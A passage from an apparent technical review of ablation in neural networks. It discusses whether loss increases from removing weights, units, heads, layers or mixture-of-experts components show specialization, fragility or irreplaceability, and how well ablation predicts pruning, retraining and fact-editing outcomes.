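They point out that the brain differs from a processor in many ways. A trained network does too. Engineers designed the processor from general-purpose circuits, whereas training can adapt a neuron to anything that reduces the loss, including a narrow topic. A language model may therefore contain parts specialized for one kind of text. But selective damage on a few tasks isn't enough to identify such parts, since it also occurs in the processor, which has none.

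Jonas and Kording think their lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, such as one kind of arithmetic. A researcher can also propose a function for a component and test it on tasks that weren't used to find the component. If a transistor belongs to an adder, disabling it should disrupt every program that uses the adder and no others. McDougall and colleagues tested head 10.7 in GPT-2 small on ordinary web text and showed that the way it lowers the correct name's score in the IOI task is just one case of copy suppression.

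## Does a larger loss increase mean more specialization or more fragility?

Suppose ablating a part raises the average loss by 0.10 nats in each of two models. In the first, the loss rises evenly across all tokens, while in the second it rises by 2 nats on just 5 percent of them. Only the part in the second model looks specialized. If a different training method doubled the average increase to 0.20 nats, the average wouldn't show whether the part had become more specialized or the model more fragile. Researchers have drawn both conclusions from results like this.

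It also matters whether anything else could do the part's job. A part with a narrow function may still be easy to replace, because another component compensates when it is missing or because a constant output works as well as the real one. A part can therefore be replaceable or not, whether the damage from removing it is narrow or broad.

### Four kinds of damage

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a single unit that responds to beds from AlexNet, an early image classifier they had trained to recognize 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Each class makes up 1/365 of the test images, so a loss of 23 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by just 0.06 points. With 200 test images per class, the largest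 of the 365 differences will be partly due to chance, but chance wouldn't explain why the large drops were in classes whose pictures contain beds.

The bed unit is hard to replace. The other units didn't make up for it, and a constant activation can't signal whether an image contains a bed. The name mover heads in GPT-2 small also have a narrow function, but ablating them does little damage on the IOI task because other heads take over.

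Removing a part that carries almost no information about the input can still cause broad damage. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few values in the residual stream that are at least a thousand times larger than the typical one. LLaMA2-13B has only two, both at the first token. Setting them to zero where they first appear raised perplexity on WikiText from 4.88 to 5,729, an increase of 7.1 nats in loss. Setting them to their average left perplexity at 4.88. The values hardly vary from one text to another, so they carry almost no information about the input, but later attention heads use them as a fixed point to attend to. Nearly all of the 7.1 nats is therefore spoofing rather than lost information.

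Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced such an activation in Llama-7B to a single weight, out of roughly 7 billion, in an early MLP block. Setting this "super weight" to zero raised perplexity on WikiText-2 from 5.67 to 1,211, a loss increase of 5.4 nats. Setting 7,000 other large weights to zero, some of them larger than the super weight, increased the loss by only 0.07 nats. Without the super weight, the model gives much more probability to common tokens. A comma, for example, becomes about ten times as likely. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent, while the damaged model's first choice was "the", at 9.0 percent.

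Yu and colleagues then restored the large activation while leaving the weight at zero. This recovered about 42 percent of the accuracy lost on a set of benchmarks, but it reversed only 0.5 nats of the 5.4-nat increase in loss, with perplexity falling from 1,211 to 721. A constant activation at one position therefore can't replace the super weight, which also affects the same channel at other tokens.

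| | Replaceable part | Irreplaceable part |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow damage | Name movers in GPT-2 small: other heads restore most of the logit difference | Bed unit in AlexNet: accuracy falls by 0.2 points overall and by 23 on youth hostels |
| Broad damage | Massive activations in LLaMA2-13B: 7.1 nats if set to zero, nothing if set to their average | Super weight in Llama-7B: 5.4 nats, with only partial recovery from restoring its activation |

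The two very large increases are in different columns, so even an increase of several nats doesn't show that a part is irreplaceable. It doesn't show specialization either, since both parts affect every kind of text.

Later work confirms that super weights exist in several models but leaves open how common they are. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, between one and six per model. Perplexity rose sharply in all five, and in OLMo-1B it went from 13 to 47,951. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights in the same type of matrix, and almost nothing changed. They conclude that not all models have super weights. But Yu and colleagues had located super weights by looking for spikes in activations, and had found that a super weight need not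 be the largest weight. The second test therefore shows that size is a poor way to find super weights, but it doesn't rule them out in those five models.

### When broad damage looks modest

Mixture-of-experts models have a counterpart to the super weight. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, one each from layers 1, 2 and 3. These "super experts" produce the model's massive activations. Removing them raised perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86, a loss increase of 1.9 nats, while removing random experts raised perplexity only to 8.71. Without the super experts, accuracy fell from 89.6 to 42.4 percent on GSM8K math problems, but only from 79.5 to 76.1 percent on an easy science test.

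In the much larger DeepSeek-R1, removing ten such experts raised perplexity from 3.33 to 5.18. This is a loss increase of 0.44 nats, far less than in Qwen3. Yet the model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest fell from 79.3 percent to zero, and its score on another mathematics test fell from 97.6 percent to 4.0 percent. One likely reason is that the model continues correct text in the perplexity test, but builds on its own earlier tokens in a long solution, where errors accumulate. Average loss on ordinary text can therefore rise only moderately even when the model has lost the ability to reason at length.

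Su and colleagues deleted the super experts' output but didn't try replacing it with a constant. A constant can replace massive activations in LLaMA2, so the right constant at the right tokens might also replace much of what a super expert does. Until someone tests this, the deletion shows that removing these experts does broad damage, but it doesn't show that they are irreplaceable.

### Memorization and single directions

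The best-known evidence for the fragility reading comes from image classifiers. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked whether networks that memorize their training data depend more on individual units. They trained three kinds of networks on images with partly or completely shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing them. They then zeroed more and more units in random order and measured how much training accuracy fell.

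Networks that had memorized labels lost accuracy after fewer ablations than networks trained on the true labels. They also lost more accuracy when the researchers added random noise to every unit. The noise result is better evidence of fragility because the noise does not depend on what any unit computes.

Shuffled labels are an extreme case, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on correctly labeled images, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images tolerated ablation better than the five that did worst. In another 192 networks with varied training settings, accuracy on new images had a rank correlation of 0.914 with the area under the ablation curve, which is larger when accuracy falls more slowly.

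Their explanation for this pattern involves capacity as well as fragility. Memorizing arbitrary labels takes more of a network's capacity than learning a general rule, so a randomly chosen unit in a memorizing network is more likely to hold something the network needs. If each unit held the labels of a few particular images, ablating it would reduce accuracy only on those images. The ablation curves show only total accuracy, so they can't distinguish this from a general loss of tolerance.

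The study also measured how selective each unit was for one class of images:

selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (sum of the two)

A unit with an average activation of 8 on cats and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.6, the difference divided by the sum. Ablating more selective units did not consistently raise the loss more. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 in networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, and −0.428 in convolutional networks trained on small color photographs. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance.

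Zhou and colleagues reproduced this result in AlexNet and showed why it doesn't count against specialization. Ablating a more selective unit did less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the class that suffered most. For more than half the units in the fifth convolutional layer, accuracy on the worst-hit class fell by over 10 points, although overall accuracy never fell by as much as 1 point. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, while removing random units barely changed it. A selective unit can therefore be very important for a few classes but barely affect average accuracy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* also found that the damage varied by class in a larger classifier, and that accuracy on some classes improved.

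Another reply is that pooling units from different layers can mislead. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) reports that selectivity tended to increase with depth, and Morcos and colleagues had found that ablation does the most damage in early layers. Pooling all the layers therefore makes units with low selectivity look important, because many of them are in early layers. Within single layers, Amjad and colleagues found that more selective units mattered more, at least in networks whose units output zero for negative inputs. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within each group disappears or changes direction when the groups are combined.

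The paradox doesn't fully settle the disagreement. Morcos and colleagues had also looked at single layers of their convolutional networks and found a negative relationship in early layers and none in later ones. Amjad and colleagues used small fully connected networks and removed many units at a time. The replies show that strong specialization can coexist with low overall damage, but they don't show that selectivity predicts overall damage in every network.

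### Disabling the best experts

Researchers often interpret a steep rise in loss as a good sign in mixture-of-experts models. In 2024, DeepSeek proposed DeepSeekMoE, which divides experts into many smaller ones and adds a shared expert that processes every token. To show that this makes the experts less redundant, its researchers disabled the experts with the highest router scores for each token and let the router choose from the rest. They did the same to a conventional model that had the same initial loss of 1.808 on the Pile. As they disabled a larger share of the experts, the loss rose faster in DeepSeekMoE, which they took to mean that each of its experts was harder to replace.

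Matching the initial loss is a sensible precaution, because it rules out the possibility that one model simply had more performance to lose. The researchers also trained both models on the same data. But the models still differed in several ways:

| | DeepSeekMoE | Conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts per layer | 63 | 16 |
| Routed experts active per token | 7 | 2 |
| Size of one expert, relative to a standard MLP block | 0.25 | 1.5 |
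| Shared experts | 1 | 0 |
| Total expert parameters | 1.89 billion | 2.83 billion |

Disabling one sixteenth of the experts removes one of the two that the conventional model would have used, and about four of the seven that DeepSeekMoE would have used. Those four small experts together are the size of one standard MLP block, while the one large expert is 1.5 times that size. The ablation therefore removes less computing capacity from DeepSeekMoE, yet raises its loss more, which supports the claim that its remaining experts are worse substitutes.

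The steeper rise could have other explanations. The conventional model needed 50 percent more expert parameters to reach the same loss, so it may have had more spare capacity. The test also makes a model run experts that the router would not normally have selected for the token, and their output may itself raise the loss. DeepSeekMoE weights each expert's output by its original router score, so lower-ranked substitutes also contribute less. How fast the loss rises therefore depends partly on how much higher the router scores its first choices than their substitutes.

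DeepSeekMoE's experts may be less redundant without being more specialized, in the sense of serving a narrow function. The test averages the loss over all the text, so it gives little information about which text the model predicts worse. DeepSeek's own results show that an expert can be hard to replace without being specialized. When the researchers disabled the shared expert and activated one more routed expert instead, the loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414. The other experts couldn't replace the shared expert, even though it runs on every token and is the least specialized of them all.

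### Seven of eight experts removed

In *From Observation to Intervention* (June 2026), Engmann, Adriano and Giese tested how much the experts in a trained model matter at individual tokens. They used OLMoE, an openly available model with 16 layers and 64 experts per layer, of which 8 run on each token. For each test, they picked 500 token positions, zeroed the active experts with the highest routing weights in one layer at each position, and measured the loss on the next token. The table gives the mean increase in loss, in nats, for three of the six layers they tested.

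| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

In the five tested layers from 0 to 9, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by at most 0.083 nats on average. In layer 15, the last, it raised the loss by 0.431 nats. But the median increase was below 0.02 nats in every layer, including the last. At layer 15, the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats at each of the worst 5 percent of positions, which accounts for at least 0.13 nats of the mean increase. Removing the experts there hardly changes most predictions but drastically changes a minority.

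Engmann and colleagues attribute the small loss increases in earlier layers to redundancy, but the experts there may just contribute very little. Removing one expert changed the residual stream about 41 times as much at layer 15 as at layer 0. If the experts could substitute for one another, each further removal should do more damage, because fewer experts remain to take over, but in the table each does less. This isn't decisive, because the researchers removed the experts with the largest weights first, so the later ones probably had less to contribute. Testing for redundancy would require measuring the effect of removing each expert alone as well as the effect of removing them together.

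The test also removes experts at only one position at a time, so it measures just the immediate effect on a single prediction. The loss could rise much more if the experts were removed throughout the text. The test would probably miss a super expert, which acts on a few tokens, such as the first, but whose removal harms predictions at many later positions.

In their audit, Engmann and colleagues mainly tested whether routing statistics can identify the experts that matter, as many methods for shrinking such models assume. They ranked experts by four statistics, including how often the router selects them and how large their outputs are. At each of 200 positions, they ablated the highest-ranked active expert and, separately, the lowest-ranked one. They did this for five layers in each of three models. In all 60 combinations of statistic and layer, the average difference in damage between the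 two ablations was less than 0.23 standard deviations, and none passed their combined tests for significance.

To check that the method could detect anything, they ranked experts by their routing weight at the token being tested. This predicted damage in OLMoE's last layer, with a difference of 0.231 standard deviations. The contrast with the other statistics is weaker than it seems, because one of the 60 combinations, in a Qwen model, had a difference of 0.222. They rejected that result because a rank-based test gave p = 0.036, above the strict threshold of 0.0025. But they accepted the check, even though it had p = 0.019 on the same test, above its own threshold of 0.01. The audit is still good evidence that these statistics don't strongly predict damage at single tokens, so a frequently used expert isn't necessarily one the model needs.

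### Repeated training data

Both readings apply to the same number in a September 2026 study. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* examines what happens when developers run out of new text and train on the same text several times. The researchers kept the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of repetitions, R. Their smallest models trained on 1.6 billion tokens in total, so at R = 32 they trained on 50 million different tokens 32 times each. Repetition harmed mixture-of-experts models more than ordinary ones. With 64 experts per layer, for example, the loss on new web text rose from 4.61 nats at R = 1 to 6.05 at R = 32, while the loss on the training text fell from 4.26 to 3.17.

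The researchers removed one expert at a time to find out what had changed inside these models. They set the expert's weights to zero, left the router unchanged, and did not increase the weights of the other selected experts to compensate. They measured the loss on 16,384 tokens of new web text and took the median increase over all experts and layers, which they call the knockout cost. Raising the repetition rate R from 1 to 32 multiplied the knockout cost by 1.1 in models with 16 experts and by 2.3 in models with 128. Dropout during training lowered the knockout cost at every repetition rate and made it grow proportionally less as R rose.

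The researchers interpret the loss increase from knocking out an expert as expert specialization. They suggest that the router settles early in training on which tokens each expert receives, so repetition exposes each expert to the same small set of examples. The expert adapts too closely to them, and the model overfits. This explanation is consistent with the results, since models with more experts overfit more and showed greater growth in the loss increase. But the loss increase is averaged over text, and the median is then taken over experts, so it measures how much the model relies on a typical expert, not how narrow the expert's function is.

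Absolute increases in loss are also hard to compare between models with different numbers of experts. With 4 experts active per token, an evenly used expert runs on a quarter of the tokens if there are 16 experts, but on only 1 in 32 (about 512 of the 16,384 test tokens) if there are 128. If knocking out an expert raised the loss equally in both models, the damage per affected token would be about eight times as large in the 128-expert model, ignoring effects on later positions. This may partly explain why the loss increase at R = 1 is larger with fewer experts. The multipliers of 1.1 and 2.3 largely avoid the problem because each compares models with the same number of experts.

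An overfitted model may also simply be more fragile. Memorization tends to make predictions overconfident, with logits further apart. If removing an expert changes every logit by the same percentage, doubling the logits doubles the changes, even if the experts do exactly what they did before. Models with more experts overfit more, so this explanation also predicts the steeper growth with 128 experts. Comparing each knockout with a size-matched null would help to separate specialization from fragility.

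Another useful test would be to repeat the knockouts on the training text. If experts have memorized particular passages, removing one should do most of its damage on those passages and might do little harm, or even help, on new text. The reported increase on new text shows that the model relies on its experts more there too, which one wouldn't expect if repetition had only made them memorize examples.

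### Does dropout change the experts or teach tolerance?

Dropout lowered both the loss increase from knocking out experts and the damage from repetition, which seems to support the link between specialization and overfitting. But dropout also trains a model to work with missing parts, which is what the knockout test measures. The experts could have stayed as specialized as before while the rest of the model learned to work without them.

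In the study, dropout set random elements of each block's output to zero. Expert output masking, which zeroes the entire output of a selected expert at random during training, also reduced overfitting. Masking is almost the same intervention as the knockout, so a model trained with it should do well on the knockout test whether or not its experts have changed.

The results at R = 1 favor the tolerance explanation, because dropout lowered the loss increase from knockout even though no data was repeated. Strong dropout also made the model's predictions worse there. A smaller loss increase thus went with a worse model on fresh data and a better one on heavily repeated data, so it isn't a reliable measure of overfitting. However, dropout also reduced the proportion by which the loss increase grew with repetition. That proportion would have stayed the same if dropout had only made every model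 more tolerant by the same factor. Dropout probably both limits memorization and makes the model more tolerant of missing parts. The researchers suggest that dropout makes the model represent features in several places, which is a form of redundancy.

Morcos and colleagues tested a similar idea directly. They trained small networks on shuffled labels with dropout rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent. The networks lost little accuracy until the share of ablated units reached the dropout rate, then lost it quickly. Networks trained on true labels with dropout had no such sharp decline. Apparently, a memorizing network can store just enough copies of what it has learned to withstand the dropout used in training. It still depends heavily on its units, but ablating only a few of them won't reveal this.

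Removing a single expert may likewise stay within the range that dropout has prepared the model for. An experimenter could test this by removing two, three or more active experts and comparing how loss rises in models trained with and without dropout. If loss in the models trained with dropout rose slowly at first and then sharply, the small increase from removing one expert would reflect learned tolerance more than a lasting change in how much they depend on experts.

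This question doesn't arise for language models trained without dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that these models were the most capable, and notes that the LLaMA developers don't report using dropout. A small ablation loss in a model trained without it needs another explanation, such as feedback between components. But if a shortage of text leads developers to repeat data and bring dropout back, ablation losses could fall from one generation of models to the next without any change in what the experts do.

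### Measurements that would separate the readings

The most direct addition would be a measure of specialization that doesn't involve ablation. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) offers two, based on a million tokens sorted into between 10 and 5,000 groups. The first compares the mix of groups among the tokens routed to an expert with the average mix for the layer, and is zero if they match. The second does the same for the tokens whose logits the expert's output raises. Comparing with the layer average matters because common words dominate any sample of text, so almost every expert processes many of them.

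Computing these scores for the models trained on repeated data would test the competing explanations of dropout's effect. If repetition makes experts more specialized and dropout prevents this, the scores should rise with R and fall with dropout. If dropout only makes the model more tolerant of knockouts, it should reduce the loss increase from knocking out an expert without changing the scores. The score for an expert's output is more informative than the score for the tokens it receives, because an expert can receive a narrow set of tokens and do something general with them.

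*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranks the neurons of mixture-of-experts models by their importance for each domain and zeroes the top 10 percent. This caused large losses on tasks from that domain, while zeroing the same number of low-ranked neurons caused small ones. The model therefore needs the high-ranked neurons for the domain. It is less certain that they are specialized, because the set for each domain includes neurons that other domains also use. Ablating only the neurons that are not shared, then testing the model on tasks from every domain, would show how narrow the damage is.

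Whether an expert can be replaced has to be tested separately. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* removes an expert's output without replacing it, while DeepSeek's test lets the router use the next-best experts instead. Running both tests on the same model would show how much of the loss increase other experts can prevent. A third run could replace the expert's output with the constant that gives the lowest loss, as in optimal ablation. If the constant prevented nearly all of the increase, as it does for massive activations, the model would depend more on the output being present than on the information it carries. If only another expert could prevent the increase, the two experts would share a function. If neither replacement worked, the experimenter would still need to measure the loss on each kind of text to learn whether the expert was a specialist or, like DeepSeekMoE's shared expert,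 something the model uses everywhere.

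## Does the loss increase predict what retraining, pruning or editing will do?

Ablating a part leaves all the other weights unchanged. Engineers usually retrain a model after pruning it, and when they edit a model, they change its weights so that it gives a different answer. The loss increase from ablation predicts the outcome of these changes only to the extent that the trained model's reliance on the part matches what the task requires.

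### One model's reliance and the task's requirements

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, separate the two for the input variables of a prediction model. Suppose a model f predicts Y from the inputs X₁ and X₂. They compare its ordinary expected loss with its loss when X₁ comes from another, randomly drawn case:

e_orig(f) = E[ L(f, (Y, X₁, X₂)) ]

e_switch(f) = E[ L(f, (Y, X₁′, X₂)) ]

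MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f)

MR is the model reliance of f on X₁. A value of 2 means scrambling X₁ doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means it makes no difference. Fisher and colleagues also allow MR to be defined as a difference instead of a ratio, in which case it is the loss increase from resample ablation of an input.

Many models may predict almost equally well and rely on X₁ to different degrees. Fisher and colleagues collect all models in a class F whose loss is within ε of a reference model's, and call this the Rashomon set, after the film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently:

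R(ε) = { f in F : e_orig(f) ≤ e_orig(f_ref) + ε }

Model class reliance is the range from the smallest to the largest MR(f) in this set. If even the largest value is low, an analyst can discard X₁ with little loss of performance. If even the smallest is high, every good model in the class must use X₁.

For example, let Y be +1 or −1 equally often, let X₁ and X₂ both equal Y, and let the model predict wX₁ + (1 − w)X₂ for some w between 0 and 1. Every such model predicts Y perfectly. Scrambling X₁ produces an average squared error of 2w², so reliance on X₁, measured as a difference in error, ranges from 0 to 2 depending on w. Someone who examined only the model with w = 1 would find heavy reliance on a variable that the task doesn't require.

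Analysts can also fit a model with and without X₁ and compare the losses. Fisher and colleagues call this algorithm reliance, and it is zero in the example. Because it compares two models, it doesn't measure how much either one relies on X₁.

The loss increase from ablating a component measures a single model's reliance on that component. The range of reliance across all good models is harder to apply to components than to inputs. An input such as a person's age is the same variable in every model, but head 9.9 of GPT-2 small has no fixed counterpart in a model trained from other starting weights. Swapping two heads in a layer doesn't change what the model computes, so the range for "head 9 in layer 9" would include the reliance on each of that layer's 12 heads. Fisher and colleagues note that computing the range for neural networks is an open problem.

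Retraining can still show something about the lower end of the range. If an experimenter removes a component, trains the rest, and gets within ε of the reference loss, the result is itself a good model that doesn't rely on the component. Failure is weaker evidence, because longer or different training might have succeeded. (Optimal ablation allows a very limited adjustment of this kind, since it tunes one constant and leaves the weights alone.)

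### Removing pixels and training again

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) measured how much difference retraining makes. Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average value cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. New networks of the same design, trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, averaged 63.53 percent.

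Retraining therefore removed about 83 percent of the damage. The original network had never seen images like these, so part of its failure was spoofing. The remaining pixels also contained much of the same information, which a new network could learn to use. The comparison doesn't separate these two causes, but either way the 76-point drop is a very poor estimate of how much the task depends on the missing pixels.

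Retraining also changed which pixels looked important. Hooker and colleagues tested three common methods of ranking pixels by importance. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-ranked pixels, which seemed to confirm the rankings. When they retrained the model, removing those pixels lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones, and often less.

They show this with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 inputs carry information about the answer. All 16 share a common source of noise, so a model can use the other 12 to subtract that noise from the informative 4. When those 12 were removed first, a fixed model quickly got worse, but a retrained model did no worse until the informative inputs began to be removed too.

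However, the retrained network is different from the original, so its accuracy can't show which pixels the original used. And if several inputs are duplicates, accuracy may stay the same until all of them have been removed. Both limits also apply to retraining after removing a component.

### Pruning heads and layers

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, pruned attention heads without retraining. In one of their models, which translated English into French, they zero-ablated each of the 96 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, one at a time. Only eight of these ablations significantly changed the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, and four of the eight raised it.

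When heads were pruned in order of importance, starting with the least important, about 20 percent of all heads could be removed from this model, and 40 percent from the language model BERT, before performance noticeably fell. Beyond that it fell sharply. A ranking by the average absolute slope of the loss as a head's output is scaled was faster to compute than the single-ablation ranking and gave better pruning results. Group effects also mattered. Keeping only the best of 16 heads in one attention layer lowered the model's BLEU score of 36.05 by 13.56 points.

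In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed a run of consecutive layers whose input and output vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, then "healed" the model with a small amount of training on web text. In Llama-2-70B, they could remove up to about half the layers before accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, collapsed to chance. In models outside the Llama-2 family, accuracy collapsed after they removed 20 to 35 percent of the layers.

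Without healing, the loss on web text jumped to the level of random guessing at about the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. With healing, the loss rose slowly and steadily, even past that point. So a healed model can have a reasonable loss even when it can no longer answer MMLU questions.

They also tried a simpler rule, removing the deepest layers except the last. Before healing, this did much more damage than the similarity rule, but after the small amount of training that healing requires, the two rules gave nearly the same results. The difference in damage before healing therefore didn't predict the difference after it. Even with healing, accuracy on GSM8K math problems and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, declined with any amount of pruning.

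### How much of the damage survives retraining

In a larger comparison, *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 design on 200 billion tokens, cut it by 50 percent with eight variants of six pruning methods, and retrained each pruned model on 50 billion tokens. The intact model's perplexity on WikiText-2 was 9.0.

| Method | What it removes | Perplexity after pruning | Perplexity after retraining |
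|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT, unstructured | single weights | 11.9 | 8.44 |
| Wanda, unstructured | single weights | 15.0 | 8.37 |
| Sheared LLaMA | channels | 15.2 | 8.63 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | two of every four weights | 20.3 | 8.90 |
| FLAP | heads and MLP channels | 57.0 | 7.97 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | two of every four weights | 67.1 | 9.15 |
| Minitron depth | whole layers | 364.2 | 9.41 |
| Minitron width | channels | 36,761.5 | 9.01 |

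The gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 8.0 nats to 0.17. Xu and colleagues conclude that perplexity right after pruning is a poor predictor of final quality. That is clearly true of the size of the damage, but perplexity predicted the order of the methods somewhat better. The rank correlation between the two columns was 0.67, although eight methods are too few to rule out chance. FLAP moved from fifth place to first.

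Deleting 16 of the 32 layers raised the trained model's loss by 3.7 nats. But in the same study, a 16-layer model trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 9.01, almost exactly the same as the 32-layer model's. Its average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.6 percent for the 32-layer model. The 32-layer model therefore relied heavily on layers that a model with somewhat more training could mostly do without for the same task.

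How much the initial choice of layers matters may depend on how much of the model the engineer removes. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compares its own criterion for choosing layers with cosine similarity in Llama-3-8B. After healing, the two performed similarly with a quarter of the model removed, but the new criterion did better with half removed. Lighter pruning usually worked better in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), but after fine-tuning, versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter code model with 10 and 15 percent pruned outperformed the version with 5 percent pruned.

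### Equal damage, unequal recovery

Two abilities that suffer similar damage when layers are removed can recover very differently with retraining. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between two and seven layers from each of four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. Function calling, which means writing a correct request to an outside program, kept at most 5 percent of its original score, and math kept at most 7 percent. Training the pruned models on one million tokens, divided evenly among six kinds of data, brought function calling back to between 54 and 97 percent of its original score, but math only to between 15 and 38 percent.

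A likely reason is that much of the initial failure was in formatting. Most of the failures in the Llama and Qwen models were structural, and the pruned Qwen model produced no readable function calls. A model may relearn a format faster than arithmetic reasoning. The healing data closely matched the tests, and the math data came from GSM8K's training set, so recovery could be worse on less similar tasks.

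Short trial runs didn't reliably predict the results of longer ones. Dhoka and colleagues fitted recovery curves to runs of up to 300,000 tokens. The curves implied that Qwen would regain no more than 10 percent of its original math score, and SmolLM2 no more than 4 percent. With 4.48 million tokens of evenly mixed training, they reached 29 and 34 percent. For Llama, the curve predicted full recovery, but math reached only 58 percent. In three of the four models, average recovery was 5 to 18 percentage points lower when only the last three layers were trained than when small matrices were added to every layer and trained instead.

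### Ablation in hybrid language models

Some recent models combine ordinary attention with components that need less compute and carry information forward in a running summary. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) ablated both kinds of component in two small models without recovery training. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 layers that use linear attention, which keeps a running summary, and 6 that use ordinary attention. Falcon-H1-0.5B runs a Mamba-2 path and an attention path side by side in each of its 36 blocks.

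| Loss on WikiText-2 (nats) | Intact | Without running-summary parts | Without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2.03 | 12.50 | 6.44 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 1.73 | 5.69 | 2.88 |

In both models, removing the running-summary parts raised the loss more. The Qwen comparison is uneven because it removes whole layers, including their MLP blocks, and removes 18 in one case but 6 in the other. The Falcon comparison is cleaner because both paths run in every block and the MLP blocks stay. MMLU accuracy fell to about chance in all four cases, so we can't use it to tell which removal did more damage.

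Borobia and colleagues also removed six random layers from the Qwen model in each of five trials. One trial removed the first layer and had a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, less than the 625 from removing the six attention layers. The average over all five was 41,154, but this mostly reflects the importance of the first layer, so it doesn't show that the attention layers are unusually dispensable.

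Measuring damage on a single test could also mislead someone choosing what to prune. Removing the Mamba-2 path from the last third of Falcon's blocks lowered MMLU accuracy from 56.8 to 53.8 percent but GSM8K accuracy from 40 to 16 percent, though the GSM8K test used only 50 problems.

Borobia and colleagues say that their experiments measure "functional dependence" at inference time and do not estimate how well a smaller model could perform after retraining. They say ablation identifies parts that are risky to remove, and that pruning would require recovery training. Their results don't show that a hybrid model trained with fewer running-summary layers would perform worse than one trained with less attention.

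### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Editing a model raises a similar problem. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the layers where an experiment locates a fact are the right place to change it. It used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, reproduces correctly.

They located facts with causal tracing, a form of denoising. The experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", and the probability of the correct completion, "Seattle", drops from 0.923 to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original outputs of a few neighboring MLP blocks and measures how much of the probability returns:

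tracing effect = p(correct, noised subject with restored outputs) − p(correct, noised subject)

For each fact, they also used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer. ROME changes one weight matrix in one MLP block. They scored the edit by how far it moved the false answer's probability toward 1:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effects and rewrite scores was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. It would be positive if facts were easiest to change where tracing finds them. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in rewrite scores, tracing alone explained 1.6 percent, and the two together explained 94.8 percent.

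The 94.7 percent figure probably reflects mostly the difference between the last layer and the rest, since the average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every other tested layer. That left little variance for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little when results were less uniform. When Hase and colleagues tested whether the edit carried over to reworded prompts, the layer explained 27.9 percent of the variance and tracing added only 2.4 points. Across several editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, tracing never added more than 3.2 points to the variance explained in rewrite scores.

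They repeated the test with an ablation, setting the MLP outputs for the subject's tokens to zero and measuring how far the correct answer's probability fell. The size of the drop didn't predict the success of edits either.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to do so. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer may outweigh the other layers' contributions without removing them. This fits Shone and Dunlap's later finding that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. An edit only has to add a new contribution that works, so it can succeed in a layer even if ablation shows that the layer's existing contribution isn't needed.

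Localization still has some use for editing. Tracing helped show that the subject's last token matters, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. The experiments covered only short English statements of fact, edits to MLP blocks, and models no larger than GPT-J.

### Which decisions can an ablation ranking guide?

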